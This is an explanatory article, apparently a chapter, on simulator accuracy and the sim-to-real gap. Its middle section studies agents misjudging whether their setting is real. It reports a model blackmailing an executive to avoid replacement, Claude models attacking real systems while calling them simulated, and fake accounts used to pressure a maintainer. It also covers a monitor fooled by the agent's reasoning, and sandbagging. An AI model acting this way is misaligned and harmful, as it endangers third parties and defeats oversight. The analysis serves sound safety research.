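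A control helps catch mistakes in the procedure. When You and colleagues gave their classifiers two sets of images from the same generator, accuracy stayed between 50.1% and 50.8%, close to chance, as it should.

The distance between the two distributions limits how accurate any classifier can be, so a high accuracy sets a minimum for that distance. A true accuracy of 80% implies a total variation of at least 0.6. Particle physicists use this test on learned detector simulators, with the trusted program Geant4 as the reference dynamics. *CaloChallenge 2022* (2024) compares 31 such simulators, partly by classifier score. *CaloClouds II* (2023) reports a score of 0.999 for an earlier model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

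Even when one classifier does no better than chance at telling simulated data from real data, another may do better. *Normalizing Flow Emulator for Gravitational Wave Detection Probability* (2026) treats random guessing by the classifier as a sign that the learned model reproduces the data well, but another possible explanation is that the classifier is too weak. In You and colleagues' tests, three network designs scored 86%, 95% and 99.7% on the same set of generated images, so a developer who tried only the first would have underestimated how distinguishable the images were from real ones. More training examples also raised accuracy.

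Or the test set may be too small. If the classifier's true accuracy is $\tfrac12+\eta$ and the developer accepts a false alarm rate of $\alpha$, Lopez-Paz and Oquab give the chance of detecting the difference as approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\eta\sqrt{n}-\tfrac12\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\tfrac14-\eta^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a true accuracy of 51% and a false alarm rate of 5%, 1,000 test episodes reveal the difference only 16% of the time, while 25,000 reveal it 94% of the time. Few robotics laboratories can record that many real episodes. And even a large test with a strong classifier covers only the policy that produced the recordings.

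### Training a simulator against a classifier

A classifier's output can also be used to train a simulator. In *SimGAN*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues at Google (2021) did this with a simulator that combines a hand-written physics engine with a neural network, which sets friction, bounciness and motor strength at every step. Because these settings depend on the robot's state, the simulator can represent a motor that weakens at high speed, or a soft floor that the engine would otherwise treat as rigid.

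They first ran an existing, imperfect walking policy in the target system and recorded 200 attempts of one to two seconds each. They then ran the same policy in the simulator. A classifier, called the discriminator, learned to estimate the probability $d$ that a transition (an observation, an action and the next observation) came from the target. The network that sets the friction and motor strength received the reward

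$$r = \log\frac{d}{1-d}$$

and learned by reinforcement learning to earn more of it, while the discriminator kept retraining on the new output. If the discriminator were perfect and saw equal numbers of both kinds, $r$ would be the log-probability ratio for that transition, in nats in favour of the target. The simulator therefore learns to produce evidence that it is real. Finally, Jiang and colleagues froze the simulator and trained a better walking policy inside it.

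Unlike conventional fitting, this method does not compare each simulated run with a matching recording. Conventional fitting failed here, probably because tiny differences at each footfall soon make two runs diverge. Policies for a four-legged robot with weakened motors earned rewards of only 189 and 199 after two versions of conventional fitting, compared with 2,484 after training against the discriminator.

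The "real" system in these experiments was a second simulation with a soft floor, weaker motors or heavier limbs, because the pandemic had cut off access to robots. Jiang and Tan (2021) report the same in Google's own account, *Learning an Accurate Physics Simulator via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. The method beat the alternatives in five of six tests, though sometimes narrowly. On the soft floor, it raised the four-legged robot's reward from 481 to 2,650, compared with 2,231 for the best alternative. The gain is good evidence that the simulator became more useful for training, but a second simulation lacks many of the faults of real hardware.

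The simulator could also earn more reward without becoming more accurate. It sometimes made episodes too long or too short, because every extra step added to its reward or its losses, and Jiang and colleagues had to add a correction. In an earlier version, the network produced the contact forces directly and could add energy to the robot, so the walking policy learned to exploit forces that did not exist in the target. *EASI*, a later method, also fits a simulator against a discriminator, but uses an evolutionary algorithm for the search.

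*Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) instead left the simulator unchanged and added a similar log-ratio to the agent's reward, which penalizes transitions that are likely in the simulator but unlikely in the target. It estimated this ratio with two classifiers, one given the state, action and next state, and the other given only the state and action. Subtracting the second classifier's output from the first's removes the effect of how often the agent visits each state and leaves the difference in dynamics. The method assumes that any transition possible in the target is also possible in the simulator.

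### Detectability and consequence

An error's detectability and its effect on the agent's results can vary independently:

| | Little effect on results | Serious effect on results |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect | Missing static on a television in the background | Objects that fall far too slowly |
| Hard to detect | A stem that swings a hair's breadth too far | A failure in one of 10,000 real episodes and none in the simulator |

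A simulator that shows a blank screen where reality shows static can be identified from a single image, but the error does no harm if the policy ignores the screen. Simulated objects that fall too slowly are also easy to notice, but a robot arm that learned to catch slipping fruit in that simulator would close its fingers too late in reality. The simulated stem's extra swing may be too small for the camera to resolve and too small to affect a grasp.

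The rare failure is much harder to find. If everything else matches, the total variation between real and simulated episodes is 0.0001, and the best possible classifier is 50.005% accurate. A test based on classification accuracy would need about a billion episodes to detect the difference reliably. Counting failures takes far fewer episodes, but the developer would still need about 30,000 real ones for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. An arm that makes 5,000 picking attempts a day would fail this way about every two days. The failure also violates Eysenbach and colleagues' assumption, because the simulator never produces it.

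Total variation distance limits how much harm a hidden error can do on average. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) points out that a bound on this distance also bounds the change in any fixed evaluation metric. If scores run from 0 to 100, a distance of 0.0001 can shift the average by at most 0.01. But if the failure injures someone, and the developer counts an injury as a loss of a million points, the same distance can lower the average by 100 points, as much as a perfect pick earns. Errors that are both well hidden and serious therefore mainly involve rare events that do great harm.

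How accurately a classifier can tell a simulation from reality does not show how harmful the simulation's errors are, even when the accuracy is high. *Matching two-dimensional statistics does not certify three-dimensional transport in battery electrodes* (Raissi and Upadhyay, 2026) studied programs that build a three-dimensional model of a battery electrode from images of flat slices, so that engineers can compute how well it conducts. A classifier recognised slices from two such programs with 99.5% to 100% accuracy, although the computed conductivity was off by only 4% to 18%. Raissi and Upadhyay then searched for structures that matched a real electrode in every standard slice statistic but conducted poorly. One conducted 86 times less than the real electrode, yet the classifier was slightly less accurate on it (95% to 97%).

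The standard statistics did not reveal this fault because they average over many short-range arrangements, while conduction depends on a few long paths through the material. Raissi and Upadhyay recommend a classifier test as a better check. It detected their bad structures, but it would also have rejected the two programs whose predictions were roughly right. It is still unknown whether a small, undetectable change could greatly reduce conductivity. When Raissi and Upadhyay limited the search to altering 3% of the volume, conductivity fell only by a factor of 1.6, and the classifier still reached 84% to 87%.

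### Where distinguishing cues come from

Missing detail is often the easiest cue to use, because it can appear in every frame. You et al. found that classifiers struggled when they saw only the broadest patterns in an image, but did well with every other range of detail. This is consistent with neural networks tending to learn fine structure last. A low-resolution camera or classifier misses such cues.

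Broken physical laws become visible only when something happens to test them. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, had video models show balls being dropped. In one model, Wan 5B, the balls fell as if gravity were 1.81 metres per second squared instead of 9.81. At that rate, a fall of one metre takes 1.05 seconds instead of 0.45. A slow fall alone is ambiguous, because a clip has no fixed scale or clock and may be in slow motion. They therefore dropped two balls at once from heights $h_1$ and $h_2$ and compared the fall times:

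$$\frac{t_1^2}{t_2^2} = \frac{h_1}{h_2}$$

Gravity, scale and frame rate cancel out, so playback speed cannot explain a violation. Most of the models failed this test too.

An observer can detect a contradiction over time only by remembering what came before. A deleted file that reappears looks normal to anyone who did not see the deletion. For an observer who remembers it, the file's return is strong evidence of a simulation, though not proof, since another user could have restored the file from a backup.

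Events that are too tidy or too rare can be a sign of simulation, as when tools never time out. To use this cue, an observer needs many episodes and must know how often the real system fails. A well-run real server may also go months without a timeout, and the observer could mistake it for a simulated one. Schnell recounts a similar mistake with text. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays by non-native English writers, and the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% on average as AI-written. Several early detectors treated predictable text as a sign of AI, but people writing in a second language can also write predictably. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the detectors flagged only 11.6%, even though AI had now edited them.

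Other cues, such as visible watermarks, are unrelated to the simulated world. Watermarks raised detection performance by about 30 points on average for the models that Wang and colleagues tested.

### Does removing cues make a simulator more accurate?

Removing a watermark makes a video harder to recognise as simulated without correcting anything in it. *RL-CycleGAN* (2020) goes further by training a network to redraw simulated camera images until a discriminator classifies them as real. This can reduce observation errors, which helps a policy that works from images. But Eysenbach and colleagues say that such methods in general ignore differences in dynamics.

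Thozhiyoor and colleagues tried two repairs to the falling-ball cue, one superficial and one deeper. They first changed the timing of the clips by a constant factor, which brought average gravity close to the right value for several models, but individual drops still varied widely. They then trained a small add-on for Wan 5B on 100 clips of single falling balls, which raised average gravity from 1.81 to 6.43. The add-on also improved two-ball drops and motion down a slope, neither of which was in its training clips. This suggests that it corrected part of the model's dynamics and not just the look of one kind of clip.

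If a developer could remove every cue, so that no observer could do better than chance under any policy, the simulator would also be accurate, because its trajectories would have the same distribution as real ones. Removing only some cues does not guarantee accuracy. Adding static to the background screen could make an easily recognised simulator hard to recognise without changing any policy's value. Adding the one-in-10,000 failure would lower an observer's best possible accuracy by at most 0.005 percentage points, but could change which policy is safe to use. To find out whether a repair made the simulator more accurate, a developer therefore has to test predictions that the repair did not target, such as the real performance of policies that were not used in the repair.

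## Agents that misjudge whether their setting is real

An agent in a simulator can observe its setting, form beliefs about whether it is real, and act on them. It may behave well because it believes it is being tested, or take risks because it believes nothing in the setting is real. For a language model, "belief" here is shorthand for what its statements, internal activity and choices indicate, which can be inconsistent with one another.

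### From simulated conduct to real conduct

The argument against relying on good conduct in a simulator has three premises.

1. An agent's observations contain cues to whether they are simulated.
2. An agent's behaviour can depend on those cues.
3. Training and testing in a simulator constrain behaviour only for the observations that the simulator produces.

It follows that good conduct in a simulator does not by itself show that the agent will behave well in reality. Suppose policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ choose the same actions for every observation the simulator can produce, but different actions for some observations that only the real system produces. Then

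$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) = J_{\text{sim}}(\pi')$$

whatever the reward. Training has no reason to prefer either policy, and no simulated test can tell them apart. For example, a shopping agent might ask before paying whenever a page contains placeholder text, and otherwise pay at once. If every simulated page has such text, this agent looks as careful as one that always asks. It need not intend to deceive anyone.

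One objection to the first premise is that developers could remove the cues. Souly and colleagues at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, report some success at this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). None of the models they tested could reliably distinguish their test episodes from real deployment data.

If an agent behaves differently in the two settings, however, an observer can use its behavior to help tell them apart. Suppose real and simulated episodes are equally common, and an agent does harm in 20% of the real ones and none of the simulated ones. An observer who guesses "real" after seeing harm and "simulated" otherwise is right 60% of the time. So if no observer can do better than 60%, the two rates of harm differ by at most 20 percentage points. Showing that they differ by at most one episode in a thousand would require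 showing that no observer can do better than 50.05%. The finding that models cannot reliably tell the settings apart is much weaker than that. An agent that can't tell them apart may also mistake a real system for an exercise.

One objection to the second premise is that a model may register a cue without using it. For example, a network can encode the colour of a web page without the colour affecting what it buys. Only experiments can show whether behaviour depends on the cue, and results so far differ between models.

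The most serious objection is to the third premise. Networks don't learn a separate rule for each observation, and some of the agents trained on simulated websites carried their skills over to the original benchmarks. A policy that is careful everywhere may also be simpler to learn than one that first looks for cues. These are good reasons to expect some good conduct to carry over, which is why the conclusion includes the words "by itself". But how much carries over depends on the model and its training, and simulated results alone aren't enough to determine it.

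### Models that say they are being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, correct or not, that it is being tested. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to the email of a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In one version, the instructions asked the model to consider whether the scenario was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was in an evaluation.

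The implications of these figures for real use depend on whether the model's belief about its setting caused the difference. Suppose a model labels its setting as real in half of its test runs and as an evaluation in the other half. The blackmail rate across the test will then be about 31%. If the belief is the cause, the rate would rise to 55% once the model believed every setting was real, and the test would understate the danger. If the belief isn't the cause, removing every sign of a test would leave the rate at 31%.

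The comparison can't show whether the model's belief affected its behavior, because the researchers did not choose what the model believed in each run. More careful reasoning in some runs might lead the model both to notice that the plot is contrived and to reject blackmail. The model's inclination to refuse could even influence its belief, if it then looks for reasons to call the scenario a test.

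To find out whether a model behaves differently because it represents its setting as a test, researchers can change that representation. They record the network's internal activity on test prompts and ordinary prompts, then fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of that activity that separates the two kinds of prompt. They then add or subtract the corresponding pattern while the model runs, which is called steering, and see whether its behaviour changes.

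*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) covers six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In every model, the best probe ranked a random test prompt above a random ordinary one more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The study also compared training stages of the Olmo model. The internal signal was present after the initial training on text, grew stronger when the model learned from example answers, and then stayed about the same, but the effects of steering grew at every stage. A developer who measured only the signal's strength would have missed its growing influence on behaviour.

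An earlier study, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), found that probes reliably separated test prompts from deployment prompts. The probe results also suggested that models may easily recognise existing tests for deception as artificial. But steering with the probes had little effect on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activity into many separate patterns, was moderately successful at recovering the hidden ability.

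A steering experiment can fail even if awareness affects behavior, because the probe may have found a pattern that only accompanies awareness. If steering does change behavior, the cause may still be something other than awareness, since changing a network's activity may disturb other things. Steering with random patterns of the same strength would help rule out this second problem.

### Real systems taken for part of an exercise

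On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed the opposite mistake. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. In such a test, the model has to find secret information on another machine. The prompt described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left a connection open. Axios corrected its article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to note that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape" their test environment.

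The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs. In all four it recognised that the system was real, and in two it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. It did not stop in any of them.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then decided that the internet was simulated, because it did not recognise the (genuine) authorities that certify websites' identities and because the systems showed the date 2026. It never revisited this conclusion.
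- An internal research model treated real systems as part of the exercise for most of its run. It later realised that its target had no connection to the exercise, and stopped.

Mythos 5's reasoning about the date shows how an accurate observation can mislead a model. A model's training data ends before people start using the model, so the correct date may seem to it to be in the future.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It said the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents that were not a controlled comparison. The test ranges were purpose-built computer networks rather than learned simulators, so the models were not misled by another model's wrong predictions.

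In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that withdrew part of the July account. The company said it should not have made strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said they were. It also disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to end it. A fault in the test software prevented this, and the model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

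METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate all four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to further transcripts and to Anthropic's employees. METR published a report on Anthropic's use of AI in its own research on 5 November, but that report is separate from the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

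### Did the stated belief drive the attacks?

For the September assessment, Anthropic's researchers cut each transcript at an important moment, edited the evidence the model could see, and let it continue. They repeated this many times and counted how often the model proceeded. In the longer replays, another Claude model wrote the computer systems' replies, so those results depend on a learned simulator.

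| Model | Unedited transcript | Added signs that the target is real | Plain statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | about 45% | about 45% | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | 69% | 67% | 0% |
| Internal model | 94.5% | – | 0% |

The plain statement differed for each model. Mythos 5 received a system reply with a line stating that the host was on the public internet. Opus 4.7 received a note from the operator prohibiting access. For the internal model, the researchers inserted the thought that the setting was real into its own reasoning.

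Opus 4.7's behaviour depended more on whether it thought it had permission than on whether it thought the company was real. It mostly agreed that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had arranged access. Evidence that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate from 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining cases involved reading rather than altering or breaking in.

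The internal model's stop, which had looked encouraging in July, turned out to be rare. In replays from the point where it had recognised the real company, it stopped within ten turns only 5.5% of the time. How often it would stop in a longer run depends on whether its decisions are independent. If it had a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping every ten turns, it would stop within 100 turns about 43% of the time. If the same reasoning led it to continue at each decision, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

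Evidence changed Mythos 5's statements much more than its actions. When signs of a real internet appeared just before it committed to its plan, the share of replays in which its output included the possibility that the target was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted just as often. Even after the plain statement, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

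The model may have concluded that it was in a simulation partly because that conclusion let it continue. Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each system reply on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the replies to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. This comparison exaggerates the bias, because the copies had to answer a direct question, while the model in the incident often didn't comment either way. The model had also read a prompt saying that it had no internet access, which gave it some reason to doubt the evidence. But for 72% of its actions, it described what it saw as part of a simulation.

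The timing is harder to explain by the prompt alone. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in about 88% of its answers to inserted questions. By the time it caused real harm, it almost never acknowledged them. The rate rose again, to about 40%, after the software replaced the long record with a summary for the second time. This suggests that the model's own accumulated reasoning helped sustain the conclusion. The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when promised that its answer was private (27%, against 13% otherwise).

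Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal activity gave weaker evidence. They detected a signal that the setting was real in 19% of the actions where the model reasoned that it was simulated. These tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

AISI saw similar behaviour in its own tests in July. According to its technical report, as quoted by Willison, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 attempts at two challenges. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, so the setting was partly simulated and partly real. In such a setting, an agent has to judge separately whether each system or person is real.

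In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project (AISI, 2026). No real-world harm resulted. AISI later gave the model a summary of its actions so far, edited to say that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the rate of attack did not fall. Mythos 5 often agreed that continuing would be harmful and then continued. It sometimes wrongly concluded that its targets were simulated but never wrongly concluded that they were real, whereas ordinary confusion would probably produce both mistakes.

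Anthropic found that a plain statement stopped the original attack, while AISI found that a similar one did not. The incidents differed, as did the placement of the warning, and placement seems to matter a great deal. Anthropic's researchers reminded Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

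A monitoring program that reads an agent's biased reasoning may also repeat the agent's mistake about whether the setting is real. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated. When the monitor saw only the actions and the systems' replies, it flagged about half.

### What newer models show

Anthropic's researchers also built a fully simulated version of the hacking test, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In replays of the AISI incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project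 in test*).

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the two newer models improved or behaved better because they recognised the test. Anthropic's simulated hacking test cannot show which explanation is right. In every harmful run, the model had correctly said that at least part of the setting was fake. The newer models reached this conclusion less often, and when they did, they caused harm less often.

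In the blackmail scenario, by contrast, models did less harm when they said the setting was a test. The difference may depend on what the model thinks the test is for. A model that suspects its honesty is being tested has a reason to behave well, while one that believes it is in a hacking exercise may conclude that the organisers want it to attack. A developer therefore can't assume that awareness of a test always makes the results look too good, or correct for it with one fixed adjustment.

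Mythos 5 readily concludes that its setting is simulated, and training may have encouraged this. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so the conclusion is usually correct there. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts by claiming that a website or application was fake. Some of these tasks were faulty and had no available solution.

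However, the training data don't give a simple explanation. On one group of computer tasks, such excuses fell from 0.65% to 0.14% of episodes during Mythos 5's training. Late in Opus 5's training, the figure was higher, at 0.21%, yet Opus 5 behaved better in the hacking test.

An experiment gives better evidence that training can reduce the bias. Anthropic's researchers took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it with more exercises meant to teach it proper limits, such as impossible tasks that reward only giving up. On a scale from 1 to 10, with higher scores meaning more biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. The tests were simulated, so the improvement may not carry over to real settings.

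### Choosing an action without knowing

An agent doesn't have to settle whether its setting is real in order to choose well. Suppose it is 99% sure that it is in a simulation. A forbidden shortcut gains 1 point if that is right and loses 1,000 if the setting is real. The expected result is

$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = -9.01$$

so the agent should not take the shortcut. More generally, if $p$ is the probability that the setting is real, $G$ the gain and $L$ the loss, the shortcut is worthwhile only if

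$$p < \frac{G}{G+L}$$

With these stakes, the agent would have to be more than 99.9% sure that nothing was real.

Mythos 5 did not reason this way. At one point in the replays, it put the probability that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to "1 to 2% or less". In the example, the expected result is about −49 at 5% and −9 at 1%, so even the lower figure would not justify the action. When Mythos 5 admitted some risk and the researchers asked this question, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

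When a system has genuine certificates and the name of an existing company, the chance that it is real is surely much higher than the overall rate of these intrusions. Anthropic's July review found them in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. An agent might argue from this rate that simulations are far more common than accidents. If the rate were the probability of a real setting, the shortcut would gain about 0.96 points on average, but it includes runs in which nothing suggested a real system.

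Checking first helps only if the agent interprets the results fairly. The internal model tested at length whether its internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. When Anthropic's researchers replayed this stage, it made the same mistake 75% of the time. Suppose a check lowers the score by 0.1 points, always recognises a simulation, and mistakes 75% of real settings for simulations. If the agent goes ahead whenever the result is "simulated", the expected score improves only from −9.0 to −6.6. The check would have to misclassify fewer than about 9% of real settings for this plan to do better than doing nothing.

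A safer rule is to act only in ways that would be acceptable whether or not the setting is real. The rule still allows some risks. Suppose an action would gain 1 point in a simulation, but in a real setting its worst outcome would be the loss of a scratch file worth 5 points. The risk is justified as long as the probability that the setting is real is below one in six.

But applying the rule crudely would ruin some tests. A hacking test requires the model to do things that would be crimes if the target hadn't consented. If the model refuses because the target might be real, the developer doesn't learn what the model can do, and may release it with safeguards that are too weak.

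Limiting a model to targets it has permission to attack solves much of this problem. Security professionals attack real systems with the owners' consent, so a model that attacks only the systems named in its task can behave the same way in a simulation and in reality. The prompts in Anthropic's incidents set no such limits, and Anthropic thinks clear limits would probably have prevented the models from reaching the internet.

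The rule has a drawback in open-ended tests, where finding an unlisted route may be part of the skill under study. Testers can reduce this problem by permitting a whole isolated network instead of naming each machine, but then they have to make sure the network is isolated.

An agent that keeps to its limits also needs an acceptable way to fail. When Anthropic's researchers told the internal model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of discovering that its original target was gone. But it ended the task only 40% of the time within ten turns of the later point at which it was weighing whether the internet was real.

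Tests presented as real may teach a model to doubt what developers say about its setting, including a true warning that a person is real. The false statement in Anthropic's prompts had the opposite effect, giving the models a reason to discount real evidence. A model that attacks only what its task permits relies less on such statements being true.

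## Training policies that survive an inaccurate simulator

An agent that acts acceptably whether or not its setting is real has less need to know which it is. Developers can pursue a similar aim in training by producing a policy that works even where the simulator is wrong. Such a policy narrows the performance gap (the difference in the policy's value between simulation and reality) but leaves the reality gap (the difference between the two environments) unchanged. The other option is to narrow the reality gap by making the simulator more accurate.

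For the strawberry arm, the first approach is to measure how stiff the stems are and enter the result in the simulator. The second is to train the arm to pick berries from stems of any plausible stiffness. Measuring takes time on the real system, while training for every stiffness usually reduces performance somewhat.

### Correcting the simulator

System identification keeps the equations of a hand-written simulator and adjusts the numbers in them. The developer records real transitions, runs the simulator from the same states with the same actions, and chooses the settings $\xi$ (such as masses, friction and motor strength) that match the recordings best:

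$$\hat\xi = \arg\min_{\xi} \sum_t \big\| s_{t+1} - f_\xi(s_t, a_t) \big\|^2$$

Here $f_\xi(s_t,a_t)$ is the simulator's prediction with settings $\xi$. A few minutes of recordings may be enough to find $\xi$, because it contains only a few numbers.

The method cannot add anything the equations leave out. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of batteries. A motor's maximum torque falls with the battery's voltage, which drops under load and depends on temperature and age, but simulators rarely include the battery. Suppose a motor delivers 10 units of torque on a full battery and 8 on a nearly empty one. A simulator with a single number for motor strength will settle on about 9, which is wrong in both cases.

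A learned residual correction fills in part of what is missing. The developer keeps the simulator and trains a network $g_\theta$ to predict its error:

$$\hat s_{t+1} = f_\xi(s_t, a_t) + g_\theta(h_t, a_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the recent history of observations and actions. In the battery example, the last few seconds of movement show how strongly the motor is responding, so the network can work out how much torque to subtract. Some versions instead alter the action before it enters the simulator, so that the simulator itself produces a more realistic result.

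Like any learned model, the correction is unreliable outside its data. It also fails when the history contains no sign of what is about to happen. *World Translation* (Yao, Chang and Chen, 2026) addresses this second problem, using the example of a legged robot that senses only its own joints and steps on something it cannot see. Suppose the foot stops at once in half of the recordings and drops another 4 centimetres in the other half, with nothing beforehand to tell the cases apart. The prediction with the lowest squared error is a drop of 2 centimetres, so a policy trained on such predictions learns to walk on ground at a height that never occurs.

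World Translation gets the missing information from the simulator, which records where its obstacles are and can therefore determine when a foot will hit one. One network takes each simulated step after it has happened and encodes the hidden cause. A second network translates this code into its real-world equivalent, and a third uses the translated code to predict the next observation. The prediction then overwrites the simulator's state, so the next step starts from the corrected position. Training does not require matching pairs of simulated and real steps, which nobody could collect because a physical collision can't be repeated exactly.

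Yao and colleagues tested their method's accuracy using two simulations with different stiffness, damping, mass and friction, one of which stood in for reality. For a humanoid robot on uneven blocks, the method's one-step error was 0.035, compared with 0.119 for a network given only the current observation and action. For a robot arm under outside forces of up to 200 newtons, the errors were 0.401 and 0.741. A residual correction based on history was more accurate than the uncorrected simulator in some conditions, but where hidden events mattered it was only slightly better than the network without history. The researchers also report better policies on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. The error figures come from single steps that each started from the true observation, so they don't measure how far a long rollout would drift.

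None of these methods can reproduce an effect that is absent from both the equations and the data. World Translation also cannot account for a load that the real robot carries and the simulated one never does, because the simulated steps contain no information about the load to translate.

### Training over many simulators

Domain randomisation accepts that the simulator's settings are uncertain. At the start of each training episode, the program draws new settings from a distribution $\mu$ that the developer has chosen, and training looks for the policy with the best average value:

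$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[J_\xi(\pi)\big]$$

For the strawberry arm, the settings could include stem stiffness, berry weight and fingertip friction. A grip that works at only one friction value will fail in most episodes, so training discourages it. The randomness that Ha and Schmidhuber added to their simulated Doom game helped in much the same way.

This protection can make a policy needlessly cautious. Suppose a fast grip earns 10 points on a stiff stem and nothing on a floppy one, while a slow grip earns 7 on either. If half the simulated stems are stiff, the fast grip averages 5 points and training favours the slow one. If every stem in the greenhouse turns out to be stiff, the arm earns 3 points less per berry than it would have with the fast grip. Yao and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off of domain randomisation, which gains robustness by giving up the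 optimal policy. A policy with a memory can recover some of the loss, for example by nudging the stem first and choosing a grip based on how it moves.

Averaging over simulators is also a weak way to enforce a safety limit. Suppose the arm may damage at most one berry in a thousand. A policy that damages none in half of the simulators and two per thousand in the other half meets the limit on average. If the real greenhouse resembles the simulators in the second half, the arm will damage twice as many berries as allowed.

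A more basic failure occurs when none of the training simulators reproduces a real effect. In *SPiDR*, As, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated race car with a simple steering model and tested it in a simulator that also included tyre forces and detailed motor behaviour. The car broke its safety limit, and kept breaking it as they widened the range of the throttle setting during training in stages, from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. This is probably because no throttle setting reproduces the missing tyre forces.

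Even simulators that are all very close to reality can lead to an unsafe policy if they err in the same direction. The proof in *SPiDR* uses two actions, each of which may lead to a permanent state that earns reward but also counts against the safety limit. With an error of 5 percentage points, the figures are:

| Action | Chance of the costly state, every simulator | Chance in reality |
|---|---|---|
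| First | 55% | 60% |
| Second | 50% | 55% |

If the limit corresponds to a 55% chance, training picks the first action because it earns more and appears to be just within the limit. In reality, only the second action is within the limit. The same thing happens however small the error is, though smaller errors lead to smaller violations.

### The best policy for the worst case

A developer who cares about the worst outcome more than the average can write that into the objective:

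$$\max_\pi\; \min_{T\in\mathcal U}\; J_T(\pi)$$

The uncertainty set $\mathcal U$ contains all the dynamics that the developer considers possible. A policy's score is its lowest value under any dynamics in the set, and training looks for the policy with the highest score. If the real dynamics are in the set, the policy's real value is at least as high as its score.

The two objectives can favour different policies. If 90% of simulated stems are stiff, the fast grip averages 9 points and the slow grip averages 7, so domain randomisation favours the fast grip. The robust objective favours the slow grip because the fast grip's worst case is still 0.

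The choice of set largely determines the result. Suppose the developer also considers a brittle stem, which breaks and damages the plant:

| Policy | Stiff stem | Floppy stem | Brittle stem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast grip | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Slow grip | 7 | 7 | −5 |
| No attempt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the set contains only stiff stems, the fast grip is best. Adding floppy stems makes the slow grip best. Adding brittle stems as well makes it best to leave the berries alone, however rare brittle stems are. A set that is too small offers no guarantee, because reality may lie outside it, and a set that is too large can produce a policy that does nothing useful.

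An engineer can give a plausible range for friction or mass in a hand-written simulator. A neural network's parameters have no such physical meaning, so it is much harder to say which versions of a learned simulator are possible. Dann and colleagues point out that robust methods often need this set of possible versions in advance, and that it is unavailable when the simulator is learned. Safety limits complicate the search further, according to As and colleagues, because the dynamics that are worst for the reward may not be the worst for safety. For instance, a floppy stem may reduce the number of berries picked, while a brittle one increases the damage.

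A policy can be trained to do well under the worst case in a set of simulators, and that set could include every simulator that fits the recordings reasonably well. These simulators would agree about situations that were recorded often. They could predict almost anything about other situations, so the policy would avoid those. Nobody can list every such simulator, but a developer can train a few and see where they differ.

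### Penalising disagreement

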